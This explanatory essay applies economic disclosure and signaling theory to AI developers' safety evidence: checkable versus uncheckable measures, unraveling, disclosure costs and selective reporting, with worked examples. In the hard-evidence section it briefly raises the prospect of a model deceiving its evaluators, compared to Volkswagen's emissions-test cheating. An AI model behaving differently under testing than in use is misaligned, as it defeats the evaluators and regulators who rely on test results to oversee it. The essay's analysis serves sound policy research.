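# Hard-evidence disclosure and over-investment in checkable AI safety measures

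## What counts as proof of safety, and what would over-investing mean?

Disclosure theory, a branch of economics, studies when a party with evidence will show it to a decision-maker. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) begins with a company that is selling new shares and presents investors with an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and a demonstration of its technology. The company chooses what to present, and investors have to judge it from what they saw and what was missing. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman showed that if buyers know a seller has proof of quality and take silence as bad news, the seller ends up showing all of that proof.

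Economists worked out most of this theory for sellers, company managers and parties to a contract. Applying it to AI developers is an inference, though the fit is close. A developer knows far more than any regulator about how safe its system is. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that users, insurers, investors and policymakers still know few details of how leading companies build, test and safeguard their systems. Outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result.

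A developer also gains when others believe that its system is safe. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code, published in July 2025, that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to release a model only after judging its most serious risks acceptable, and to report that assessment to the Commission's AI Office. If the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model, they need not bring in independent evaluators or publish a summary of the report. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to help developers win government and enterprise contracts and to make their risks easier to insure. They warn that without such audits, less cautious companies can make similar safety claims at lower cost.

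The developer therefore has the same audience in mind when it decides which safety measures to fund and which results to show.

### Hard evidence, cheap talk and costly signals

Hard evidence is a document, test result or record that its holder can withhold but cannot fake, so whatever it shows is true. In *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, Bull and Watson (2004) make this definition exact using the states of the world in which a document exists. Their example is a debtor who says she has paid. A canceled check or a receipt from the creditor exists only if she did pay, but she may be able to find a friend to testify that she paid even if she didn't. Bull and Watson call the testimony a "cheap document" because it is available in every state, and they count every other document as hard evidence.

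Their framework also covers non-disclosure. If a document can exist only when the debtor has paid, showing it is positive evidence of payment, and failing to show it is negative evidence, pointing towards non-payment. The strength of the negative evidence depends on whether the person holding the document would want to show it. A debtor with a receipt wants to produce it, so failing to do so suggests the debt is unpaid. A creditor's failure to produce a copy is weaker evidence, because a creditor who had one would prefer to withhold it.

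For an AI developer, one piece of hard evidence would be a hardware-generated record that the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were in encrypted storage on a given date, provided that nobody could forge the record. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that outsiders can struggle to verify even a car. Volkswagen had installed software that recognized official tests and cut emissions while they ran, so the readings were genuine but misleading. Similarly, a safety test is hard evidence of how a model behaved during the test. It is evidence about ordinary use only to the extent that the model behaves the same way there, which is why the EU chapter asks developers to minimize the risk that a model deceives its evaluators.

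Cheap talk is a statement that anyone can freely make and nobody can check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) lists typical developer claims, including a promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests". A careless developer can make that promise as easily as a careful one. By 2020 more than 80 AI organizations had published statements of principle, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". The 2020 report is the best-known early call for something firmer. It points out that passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, institutions and technology behind airline safety, not because of the maker's publicity. It asks AI developers for "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough to be false, for which people can offer evidence and arguments. This is a looser standard than hard evidence, because the evidence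 for a verifiable claim may only make it more or less likely.

A costly signal persuades in a different way, because sending it would cost the wrong people too much. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined employers who cannot see how productive applicants are. Some applicants produce 1 and others produce 2. Education adds nothing to anyone's output, but *y* units of it cost the less productive group *y* and the more productive group only *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants stay away if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, so *y*\* must be above 1. The more productive ones study if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, so *y*\* must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

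Signaling can also be wasteful. If the threshold is 1.5, a productive worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. If the groups were equal in size and nobody got an education, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5, so both groups lose from the signaling. Raising the threshold wastes more resources without sorting workers any better. Spence called systematic overinvestment in education "a distinct possibility".

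An AI example would be a legally binding promise to compensate anyone the system harms, because a developer expects to pay far less if its system is safe. Delaying a release is a more doubtful example. Delay is costly, but it separates safe developers from unsafe ones only if it costs the safe ones less, and lost sales may hurt both equally.

Hard evidence works without such a difference in cost. A canceled check convinces a court even though it is free to produce. Education in Spence's example is wasteful because it is useful only as a signal, whereas encryption protects a model's weights whether or not a regulator knows about it. The concern with safety measures is therefore how much of a useful thing a developer buys and what it gives up to do so.

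### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

Economists use *type* for what the informed party privately knows about itself. Here, a developer's type is how safe its system is. The regulator's *belief* is its best estimate of that type, given what the developer has and hasn't shown.

An *equilibrium* is a situation in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. Spence explained it as a loop. Employers start with beliefs about what a diploma means and set wages accordingly. Applicants respond to those wages, and employers then find out how productive their new staff are. If what they learn contradicts their beliefs, they revise them and the loop starts again. The loop settles when the beliefs produce behavior that confirms them.

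Applied to safety, equilibrium means that each developer does as well as it can, given how the regulator will interpret what it shows or leaves out, and that the regulator's interpretation of silence is correct on average. Suppose the regulator assumes that developers who stay silent about a certain test have a 3% chance of a serious incident each year. If the silent developers really do average 3%, and none of them would gain by disclosing, that is an equilibrium. If they average 6%, the regulator should eventually notice and become more suspicious, and some developers will then find silence less attractive. Even in equilibrium, the regulator can misjudge individual developers, giving a silent one with a 1% risk too little credit and one with a 5% risk too much.

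Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018), in *Disclosure and Choice*, study an agent who picks a project and later decides what to reveal about the outcome. The agent is tempted to pick a worse project because it will look good. In equilibrium, the observer expects this and allows for it, so the agent ends up with the worse project without misleading the observer.

Real regulators may learn more slowly than Spence's employers, who hire repeatedly and see how each worker turns out. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 developers, and the worst accidents it aims to prevent may never have happened before. A regulator could therefore misread silence for years without seeing evidence of the mistake. Equilibrium shows where incentives lead once everyone understands them, but not how soon people get there.

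### Checkable and uncheckable measures

A safety measure is checkable if a developer can show its benefit to a regulator with hard evidence. It is uncheckable if its benefit is just as real but the developer cannot show it that way.

The EU chapter calls for both. For unreleased models, it asks developers to encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security, keep the keys on a dedicated security chip, and maintain a registry of every device that holds a copy. An inspector can check these directly. The chapter also asks developers to promote a healthy risk culture. According to an explainer by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, this includes regularly informing employees about the whistleblower protection policy and allowing them to challenge decisions internally. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also mentions reporting channels that people actually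 use and that lead to an appropriate response.

A developer can document part of such a culture by producing its whistleblower policy and the email that announced it. The benefit, though, comes from engineers who voice their doubts and managers who take them seriously. A company whose staff are afraid to speak can produce the same documents, so as evidence of a good culture they are close to what Bull and Watson call "cheap documents". The number of reports that staff file is also inconclusive, because a low number could mean few problems or a lot of fear.

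How well a developer can prove it has taken a safety measure doesn't show how valuable the measure is. Encryption may prevent a catastrophic theft, or it may protect a model that nobody wants to steal. A habit of reporting doubts may catch a flaw that no test was looking for, or it may only take up time in meetings. A regulator that ranks measures by how well developers can prove them is ranking the strength of the evidence rather than the value of the measures. Brundage and colleagues draw a related distinction between verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyzes the properties of a system or organization. A developer could pass a verification of its encryption but do badly in an evaluation of its overall security.

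The line between the two kinds of measure can also move. The audits proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* would give outside experts access to governance records and staff interviews, which might let a trusted outsider vouch for some of a company's culture. Brundage notes that the information needed to demonstrate safety may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property, so a developer may be able to prove things to an inspector bound by a confidentiality agreement that it cannot safely prove to the public. Some of the gap will probably remain. Brundage and colleagues, whose 2020 report set out to widen the range of claims that outsiders can verify, acknowledge in its first footnote that "Not all important claims admit verification".

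### Absolute and relative over-investment

Calling spending excessive requires a standard of comparison. Economists use the *first best*, which is what an imagined planner would choose if they could see everything and counted all costs and benefits, including harm to people outside the company. The planner would keep spending on a safety measure until the last dollar prevented exactly one dollar of expected harm. Ben-Porath and colleagues use a simpler version, where the first-best project is the one with the highest expected outcome.

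A developer's own goals may differ from the planner's. In the same paper the agent's payoff is

α*x* + (1 − α)*b*,

where *x* is the true outcome, *b* is what the observer believes about it before it becomes known, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Read *x* as actual safety and *b* as the regulator's belief, and α becomes the developer's *own stake*, the weight it puts on being safe as opposed to looking safe. A developer might have a large own stake because an accident would ruin it, or because its staff care about the people at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.2. An improvement of one unit that the regulator sees and credits in full is worth 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 to the developer. The same improvement, if it leaves the regulator's belief unchanged, is worth only 0.2. At α = 1 the two would be worth the same.

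This gap could distort spending in two ways. *Absolute over-investment* means spending more on a checkable measure than in the first best. *Relative over-investment* means giving the checkable measure too large a share of effort, even if the amount is not too high. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. They assume that the planner would put 60% of any total budget into the checkable measure.

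| | Checkable measure | Uncheckable measure | Checkable share | Absolute over-investment | Relative over-investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (first best) | 6 | 4 | 60% | – | – |
| Developer A | 8 | 4 | 67% | yes | yes |
| Developer B | 5 | 1 | 83% | no | yes |
| Developer C | 7 | 7 | 50% | yes | no |

Developer B's budget is badly lopsided, yet it spends too little on both measures. A regulator that saw the 83% and told it to cut back on encryption would make matters worse unless the money went to the uncheckable measure. By contrast, society would be better off if Developer A cut its checkable spending by 2 million. We have some reason to expect developers like B, because a company that bears only part of the harm it might cause has too little reason to spend on safety in general, and a reward for provable safety may raise its checkable spending towards the right level without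 changing its other safety spending.

Grossman and Milgrom worked out whether sellers will disclose the evidence they have when their quality is already fixed. An AI developer's safety is not fixed, because the company is still deciding what to fund, and those decisions may change if it expects regulators to judge it on what it can show. Ben-Porath and colleagues found that when projects differ in how likely they are to yield evidence, an agent who controls disclosure favours those more likely to yield it.

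## Why does silence lead to full disclosure?

Suppose an AI developer's safety level is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and a regulator considers all five equally likely. The developer has a test report that proves its exact level. It can show the report or withhold it, and it wants the regulator's estimate of its safety to be as high as possible. The regulator knows all of this except the level.

If the regulator draws no conclusion from silence, it will estimate a silent developer at the average, 50. Developers at 75 and 100 do better by disclosing their reports, so they disclose. A silent developer must then be at 0, 25 or 50, and the regulator's estimate falls to 25. Now a developer at 50 gains by disclosing, and the estimate for those still silent, at 0 or 25, falls to 12.5. A developer at 25 then discloses too, and the regulator can conclude that any developer still silent is at 0.

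| Possible levels of a silent developer | Regulator's estimate | Levels that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 75, 100 |
| 0, 25, 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0, 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

Economists call this collapse *unraveling*. The rounds only illustrate the reasoning. A regulator and a developer who can both think it through will go straight to the outcome in the bottom row, because in every other row someone wants to change what they are doing.

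The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Unless all silent developers are equally safe, at least one is safer than their average and gains by disclosing. The probabilities affect only how much it gains. If 99% of developers were at 100 and 1% at 0, the regulator would rate a silent developer at 99, and the safe ones would still disclose to gain one point.

Unraveling leaves some of the developers who disclose worse off. If nobody could prove anything, the regulator would estimate every developer's safety level at 50. A developer at 25 would prefer that, and it discloses only because silence would now get it an even lower estimate. The regulator's estimates still average 50 once everyone's level is known, so the safer developers' gains equal the less safe developers' losses.

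### Apples in a box

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with a seller of boxed apples. Customers can tell from the size of a box that it holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and can choose what to print on the label, as long as it is true. If the label is blank, customers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have printed "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", they can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more.

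Here the seller can be vague as well as silent, and customers treat both the same way. They assume the worst consistent with what the seller has disclosed, which is known as *skeptical inference*. A seller who expects this has no reason to be vague.

Most products differ in more than one respect, so Grossman describes quality as a vector, or list of characteristics. The seller can name any set of lists that includes the true one, and customers rank the lists by how much they would pay for each. Suppose a seller narrows the possibilities to three lists, worth $30, $60 and $70. Customers will assume the $30 list is the true one, because a seller with either of the others would have ruled it out. For an AI developer, the list might include its encryption, results on several safety tests and record of incidents. If the developer reported everything except one test result, a skeptical regulator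 would assume the worst possible result on that test.

Grossman's proof starts from the price a seller could always get by telling the whole truth. If a good product and a bad one carried the same vague label, customers would pay something between the two values. The seller of the good product could earn more by stating its exact quality, so it would not use the vague label.

This works even for a monopolist selling a new product to customers it will never deal with again. Grossman chose that case because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. He thought the result "reasonably obvious" where new sellers can freely enter the market. Customers don't need past experience of the seller, because they can work out what silence means by asking which sellers would profit from staying silent. A regulator with only a handful of AI developers to learn from could, in principle, reason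 the same way.

The argument generalizes a result about bidders for a company's shares from Hart and Grossman (1980), *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*. Both papers bear on whether the law should require disclosure or only forbid lies. Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure adds nothing useful where disclosure is free, but he warned readers to treat this conclusion "with extreme caution" because it may not hold when disclosure is costly.

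### Why nobody can do better than the truth

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) studies what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses what to show a decision-maker. He worked out a sales encounter in detail and also gave a regulated firm and its regulator as an example, so the only inference here is extending that example to AI developers.

A salesman has a fixed number of pieces of data about a product. His report to the buyer can be as vague as he likes, but it must be true. The buyer then decides how many units to buy at a given price, and he buys more when he expects higher quality. The salesman earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold.

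Milgrom sets three conditions for an equilibrium. The buyer must buy the best amount given his beliefs, whatever report he hears. The salesman must choose the report that sells the most. And the buyer must interpret each report correctly, by knowing what data would lead the salesman to make it. Because the buyer must respond sensibly even to a report he didn't expect, there can be no equilibrium in which he ignores every report and the salesman therefore tells him nothing useful.

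The salesman fully discloses in every such equilibrium (Proposition 6 of the paper). Full disclosure here means that the buyer expects the same quality as if he had seen all the data, so the salesman can leave out details that don't change that estimate. Saying "at least six apples" also counts if the buyer correctly takes it to mean six.

For the proof, write *x* for what the data show, *r*(*x*) for the report that the salesman makes when he has those data, and *b* for the quantity that the buyer purchases after a report. The salesman could always have reported *x* exactly. Since he chose *r*(*x*), it must sell at least as much:

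*b*(*x*) ≤ *b*(*r*(*x*)).

The buyer purchases more only when he expects higher quality. So the quality he infers from the report can't be lower than the quality he would expect from the full data. His interpretation is also correct, so what he infers is the true average quality across all the cases in which the salesman would make that report. With θ for quality and E for an average, or expected value, this becomes

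E[θ | *x*] ≤ E[θ | *r*(*x*)].

The vertical bar means "given". In words, no set of data leaves the salesman worse off than full disclosure would.

The next step is to average both sides over all the data that the salesman might have. By a standard identity in probability theory, the two averages are the same:

E[ E[θ | *x*] ] = E[θ] = E[ E[θ | *r*(*x*)] ].

Each equals the quality the buyer expected before he heard anything. Evidence can raise or lower his estimate, but if his beliefs are correct, the rises and falls cancel out on average.

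If the right-hand side of the inequality were larger for some data and never smaller, its average would be larger too. The averages are equal, so the two sides must be equal for all data. The salesman can't do better than full disclosure either, and the buyer learns everything relevant.

The five safety levels average 50, so the regulator's estimates must also average 50. No developer will accept an estimate below its true level, because it can show its report. If one developer's estimate were above its true level, another's would have to be below to keep the average at 50, so every estimate must equal the true level. Suppose developers at 0 and 25 both stayed silent and the regulator put them at 12.5. The first would be overrated by 12.5 points and the second underrated by the same amount, so the second would disclose.

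In Milgrom's model, the buyer's skepticism follows from the equilibrium and doesn't have to be assumed. If a regulator took "at least 25" to mean 50, a developer at 25 would make that statement and get a better estimate than it deserved, which the proof has just ruled out. The regulator must therefore infer the worst value consistent with the statement, which here is 25.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, distinguish two results. Full disclosure is an equilibrium because a sender who conceals something expects the receiver to assume the worst. It is the *only* equilibrium because, in any group of types that send the same message, at least one strictly prefers to separate itself from the rest. They call this second argument the more powerful one, but it also fails more easily than the first.

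### What the argument assumes

The evidence has to be impossible to fake. Otherwise a developer at 0 could produce a report showing 100, and reports would be no more credible than unsupported claims. Milgrom suggests that product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws could keep a salesman honest. Grossman argues that if anyone can check a claim for free after the sale, honest sellers will guarantee it, and customers will assume that a seller who refuses is lying.

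Full disclosure requires that showing the evidence impose no burden on the sender, because some types gain little from it. In the safety example, a developer at 25 gains 12.5 points in the last round, so it would stay silent if showing the evidence made it lose 15 points. The burden includes making the evidence understood. Grossman notes that a doctor who wanted to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers might first have to put the patient through four years of medical school. The receiver's attention can also be limited. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favorable items and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item he was shown.

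The receiver also has to know that the sender has the evidence. Milgrom acknowledges that his model assumes an extreme version of this, in which the buyer can in effect verify both information about the product and statements like "I have reported everything I know."

Suppose a developer shows a regulator three good test results. If the regulator knows that the developer ran five tests, it can ask about the other two or assume that they went badly. If it doesn't know how many tests there were, the developer can claim that there were only three. A developer that ran only three can't prove it, and if the regulator assumes that every developer with three results is hiding something, it will be unfair to the honest ones. This problem doesn't arise in Milgrom's model because the buyer knows how many pieces of data the salesman has. Milgrom suggested making that number uncertain as a promising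 extension, but left it to others.

Hard evidence that nothing is missing is difficult to get. A test report can prove that a test took place and gave a certain result. To prove that it has reported every test, a developer would need a document that could exist only if there had been no others. Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, makes the same point about an expert who hands over every certified document he has and still cannot prove that there are no more. The EU code's registry of devices that hold a copy of a model's weights also has this weakness. An inspector can examine each device on the list, but that doesn't show the list is complete.

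A regulator can get around some of this by deciding in advance what it wants to see. Grossman observes that if only a few specific facts matter, the buyer can ask about them. A regulator that named five tests would know if a developer had reported only three. But it can only name the tests it has thought of. Grossman's contrasting example is a house, which has so many possible defects that a buyer may not know what to ask.

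Silence leads to full disclosure only if all senders want to move the receiver's belief in the same direction and the receiver knows which direction. This is usually a reasonable assumption for safety, since a developer seeking approval wants to look safe. If some developers wanted to look unsafe, perhaps to qualify for a grant to improve their security, the regulator would not know which missing results to be suspicious of.

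Silence leads to full disclosure only if the receiver is actually skeptical of it and the sender expects that skepticism. In the model, the receiver is skeptical only because everyone reasons well about everyone else's motives. A regulator that kept rating silent developers at 50 would overrate those at 0 and 25, who would then have no reason to disclose.

Finally, the sender has to be able to prove every quality that the receiver cares about. Grossman's examples of cases outside the theory include a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy", and a doctor who knows he is the best in existence but can't prove it to a patient. He turned to warranties for such cases. Many safety measures can't be proved either. Suppose a regulator cares equally about a developer's encryption and its safety culture, but developers can prove only the encryption. Unraveling will reveal how good each developer's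 encryption is. But if encryption and culture are unrelated, the regulator will still give every developer the same average score for culture.

But the proof doesn't have to be exact. Mathis shows that when every sender wants to look as good as possible, it is enough for each type to be able to prove that it is at least as good as it really is. A developer at 75 needs only a result that no developer below 75 could have obtained. It doesn't have to prove that it is below 100, because the regulator will assume that anyway.

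### Senders who want different things

Later economists kept the assumption of hard evidence but changed what the senders want. In Milgrom and Roberts (1986), *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, every sender still wants to push the receiver in a known direction. Mathis lists this paper among those in which the receiver can always interpret the evidence skeptically, by assuming the lowest type that fits it, or the highest if senders want to look low.

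Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, consider several parties who can disclose information before they interact. For example, a firm may want its rivals to believe its costs are low, so that they will produce less. If each party benefits when the others think better of it, and each can prove a true lower bound on its own type, then everyone discloses in every equilibrium. The paper also gives examples of games without full disclosure.

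The sender's wishes can also depend on the facts. Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, allow for this and find conditions under which full disclosure is still the only equilibrium. Mathis gives an example of preferences that meet these conditions. A doctor examines a patient, who then decides how much surgery to allow. Both want more surgery when the patient is sicker, but the doctor wants less than the patient does if the patient is fairly healthy, and more if the patient is very ill.

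When the doctor is vague, the worst assumption the patient can make, from the doctor's point of view, is now a moderate illness, the point at which the two would agree on how much to operate. If the patient is actually healthy, this assumption leads to more surgery than full disclosure would, and the doctor already thinks full disclosure leads to too much. If the patient is very ill, it leads to less surgery than full disclosure would, and the doctor already wants more. In both cases, the doctor does better by being precise.

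*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) turns this into a general test. An arrow runs from one type to another whenever the first would gain from being mistaken for the second. The worst-case type in any group is one that no other member of the group wants to imitate. In the safety example all the arrows point upward, so the worst case is always the lowest level. In the surgery example they point away from the middle.

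Full disclosure is an equilibrium if two conditions hold. First, every message must have a worst-case type among the types that could have sent it. Second, each type must be able to send a message that no type wanting to imitate it can send. If the arrows never form a loop, every group of types has a worst-case type, so the first condition holds and only the second needs checking.

Loops can form when the receiver doesn't know what the sender wants. Hagenbach and colleagues describe an adviser who secretly favors one of two policies and has evidence about which is better. An adviser who favors policy A but has evidence for B would like to pass for one who favors B but has evidence for A, and vice versa. If the adviser stays silent, whichever policy the decision-maker chooses will please one of these two types of adviser. Full disclosure then requires a third option, such as keeping the status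 quo, that the decision-maker would be willing to choose and that both types would find worse than revealing the truth.

Skepticism therefore still applies in a more general form, in which the receiver interprets vagueness in a way that gives the sender no reason to be vague. The guarantee that full disclosure is the only equilibrium fails more easily. Ali and colleagues give the example of a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a product. If she does, the monopolist will charge her exactly that much, so she gains nothing from full disclosure, and many outcomes are possible, including no disclosure at all. By analogy, if a regulator responded to every proof of extra safety with costlier requirements, developers might also have nothing to gain from disclosing.

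### Quality as a given

In all these models, the sender's type is fixed in advance. Grossman calls the product's quality "exogenous", meaning set outside the model, and Milgrom's salesman had no part in making what he sells. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, lets the sender first decide what to investigate in secret. The receiver is still as skeptical as possible and still learns everything the sender discovered. The sender chooses what to find out about the facts but cannot change them.

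In the safety example, the regulator learns through unraveling that a particular developer is at 25, but not whether that developer could have reached 75 or what doing so would have cost.

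## When does full disclosure fail?

In the five-level example, a developer at 25 disclosed only because the regulator would have given it a lower estimate if it had stayed silent. Unraveling stops if such a developer can do just as well by staying silent. Economists have found several ways this can happen, even when the evidence is hard and the regulator interprets silence correctly. Disclosure would be even less complete if the regulator naively rated silent developers too highly, or if some qualities were impossible to prove.

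Suppose from now on that a developer's safety level is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The average is 50, and developers below any given level average half that level, so those below 40 average 20. The models below describe companies and investors, except for two 2026 models of rivalry between AI laboratories. Applying the others to AI developers and regulators is an inference.

### The price of proof

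Suppose that disclosure costs a developer *k* points, meaning that it would accept an estimate *k* points lower to avoid the expense. The money might go on an outside audit, or on removing sensitive details from a report. A developer at level *x* ends up with *x* − *k* if it discloses, while silence gets every developer the same estimate. Disclosure therefore pays only above some cut-off, *t*. A developer exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between disclosing, which leaves it with *t* − *k*, and silence, which the regulator reads as the average of everyone below *t*:

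*t* − *k* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*k*.

If *k* is 20, developers below 40 stay silent and the regulator rates them all at 20. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, Smith traces this model to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983).

When disclosure costs 20, even developers at 39 stay silent. If the regulator rated silent developers at 0, only those below 20 would stay silent. But those developers average 10, and once the regulator rates silent developers at 10, those between 20 and 30 prefer silence too. That raises the average to 15, so those up to 35 stay silent too, and this continues until the cut-off reaches 40. If disclosure costs 50 or more, no developer gains by disclosing.

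The cost in points depends on how much a higher estimate is worth to the developer. A $2 million audit is equivalent to 20 points if the developer values each point at $100,000, but only 2 points if it values each at $1 million. In the second case, only developers below 4 points stay silent. Developers are therefore more likely to disclose when the stakes are high, even if the evidence is expensive.

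Developers as a group would be better off if none could disclose. The regulator's estimates average 50 either way, but with *k* at 20, 60% of developers lose 20 points each by disclosing, an average loss of 12 across all developers. Only those above 70 end up with more than the 50 they would get if nobody disclosed. Smith points out that a firm would therefore like to commit to never disclosing, although society may lose if other people could have used the information.

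The cut-off also affects which improvements earn credit. With *k* at 20, a developer that rose from 10 to 35 would stay silent, and the regulator would still rate it at 20. A developer that rose from 40 to 65 would gain 25 points.

### Nothing to show, or something to hide

Disclosure can also fail when it is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One answer, which Jung and Kwon (1988) developed in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information to release, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no information.

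Suppose that a developer has a report proving its safety level with probability *q*, whatever that level is. A developer without a report can't prove that it has none. Developers with a report show it if their level is above a cut-off *t*, so the silent ones fall into two groups:

- A share 1 − *q* of all developers have no report. They average 50.
- A share *q* × *t*/100 have a report and withhold it. They average *t*/2.

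The regulator reads silence as the average of the two groups, weighted by size. A developer at the cut-off gets *t* by disclosing, and it is indifferent if silence gets it the same:

*t* = [50(1 − *q*) + (*q* × *t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [(1 − *q*) + *q* × *t*/100].

Writing *u* for *t*/100 and multiplying out gives

*qu*² + 2(1 − *q*)*u* − (1 − *q*) = 0.

The positive solution is *u* = [√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)]/*q*. Because *q* equals (1 − √(1 − *q*))(1 + √(1 − *q*)), this simplifies to

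*t* = 100 × √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

If *q* is 0.75, the cut-off is 100 × 0.5/1.5, or 33.3. Out of 100 developers, 25 have no report and average 50, while another 25 withhold a bad one and average 16.7. Together they average 33.3, so the regulator is right to assume that value for a developer that discloses nothing.

| Chance that a report exists | Cut-off | Developers who stay silent | Silent developers who are withholding a report |
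|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 33.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 24.0 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |

Full disclosure can fail even if the regulator has only a little doubt about whether a developer has a report. When 99% of developers have one, those who score below 9.1 can still withhold it. The regulator knows that nine out of ten silent developers are doing this, but can't distinguish them from the developers who have no report.

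Developers with bad results gain at the expense of those with no results, but no money is wasted, unlike in Verrecchia's model. At *q* = 0.75, a developer that never ran the test gets an estimate of 33.3 instead of 50, and one that ran it and scored 5 also gets 33.3.

The regulator is still skeptical of silence. Smith cites Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), who found that the equilibrium estimate of a silent party's quality is the lowest that any pattern of withholding could justify. Smith also shows that if quality is normally distributed, the probability of disclosure doesn't depend on the average quality or its spread. If the whole industry became 20 points safer and the regulator knew it, the cut-off for disclosure would rise by 20 points. A regulator therefore shouldn't take frequent disclosure as a sign that an industry is safe.

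Withholding sometimes comes to light later. Jung and Kwon consider what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. A manager who had kept quiet may then release information showing that things are not as bad as investors fear, which reveals that the manager had been withholding it. Similarly, an AI developer with a test result of 30 might stay silent until outside researchers find a flaw that lowers the regulator's estimate to 15. The developer would then gain by producing its old report, but the date on the report would show that it had withheld the result.

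The cost of disclosure and doubt about whether a report exists reinforce each other. If disclosure costs 20 points and a report exists with probability 0.75, the cut-off rises to 56.3, higher than either problem would produce alone. Some developers of above-average safety then stay silent, and the regulator estimates their safety at 36.3. A developer may also decide not to run a test, which adds to the doubt about what evidence other developers have.

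### The best few results

A regulator may know exactly how many results a developer has but be unable to study them all. Milgrom (1981) models a buyer with the same problem, who can take in only *m* of a salesman's *N* pieces of data. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the *m* most favorable pieces (Proposition 7). This result assumes that each piece is an independent clue to quality and that a higher value is always better news.

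The proof depends on how the buyer interprets the salesman's report. If the report is vague, the buyer assumes the lowest value it allows. He assumes that each missing piece is no better than the worst one he was shown, and if the salesman reports fewer than *m* pieces, he assumes the worst possible values for the shortfall. His estimate then rises with every value reported, so the salesman reports the highest ones, which makes the buyer's assumption about the missing pieces correct.

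Suppose a developer's safety is the average of five test results, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 regardless of the others. The regulator has time to check only two. The developer shows its best two, 90 and 70. The other three must lie between 0 and 70, so the regulator puts them at 35 each and estimates the developer's safety at (90 + 70 + 3 × 35)/5 = 53. If the developer had shown 90 and 10 instead, the regulator would have put the other three at 5 each and estimated 23.

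The regulator has lost information, even though it isn't fooled. Its estimate would be 53 whether the three missing results were 68, 66 and 60 or 10, 5 and 0.

Even so, the regulator can learn more from a developer's own selection than from a random one. If the regulator drew two of the five results at random, it would learn nothing about the other three, and its estimate would typically be off by about 10 points. If the developer shows its best two, the estimate is typically off by about 7 points, because the regulator knows that the other three are no higher than the lower of those two.

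This works only if the regulator knows how many results there are. If a developer had run 50 tests instead of five and its best two results were still 90 and 70, the correct estimate would fall from 53 to 36.8. Passing off 50 tests as five would gain the developer about 16 points. Limited attention therefore does much more damage when the regulator is also unsure what evidence exists.

### A regulator that sets its terms afterwards

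In the examples so far, a higher estimate always benefits the developer. That may not be true if the regulator decides what to demand after it sees the evidence. Ali and colleagues describe a buyer in this position, where a monopolist sets the price after seeing her proof of what the product is worth to her.

Suppose each buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If buyers never disclose, the monopolist charges 50, half of them buy, and the average gain per buyer is 12.5. If all buyers prove their exact value, they gain nothing. Now suppose buyers above 50 prove only that their value is between 50 and 100, those between 25 and 50 prove only that their value is in that range, and so on, with each range half as wide as the one above. The monopolist does best to charge the bottom of each range, because a higher price would lose too many sales. Everybody buys, and the average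 gain is 16.7.

Skepticism holds this arrangement together. If a buyer makes any other statement, the monopolist assumes the highest value consistent with it and charges that.

In *information design*, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what the receiver will learn. Ali and colleagues prove that voluntary disclosure has equilibria that come as close as one likes to any combination of payoffs that such a rule could produce. The result requires that the sender never strictly gains from revealing everything, that every message has a worst-case type, and that some technical conditions hold. Under these conditions, the model predicts very little about how much anyone will disclose. For example, insurance customers who can prove how risky they are could end up better or worse off than if disclosure were impossible, depending on the equilibrium.

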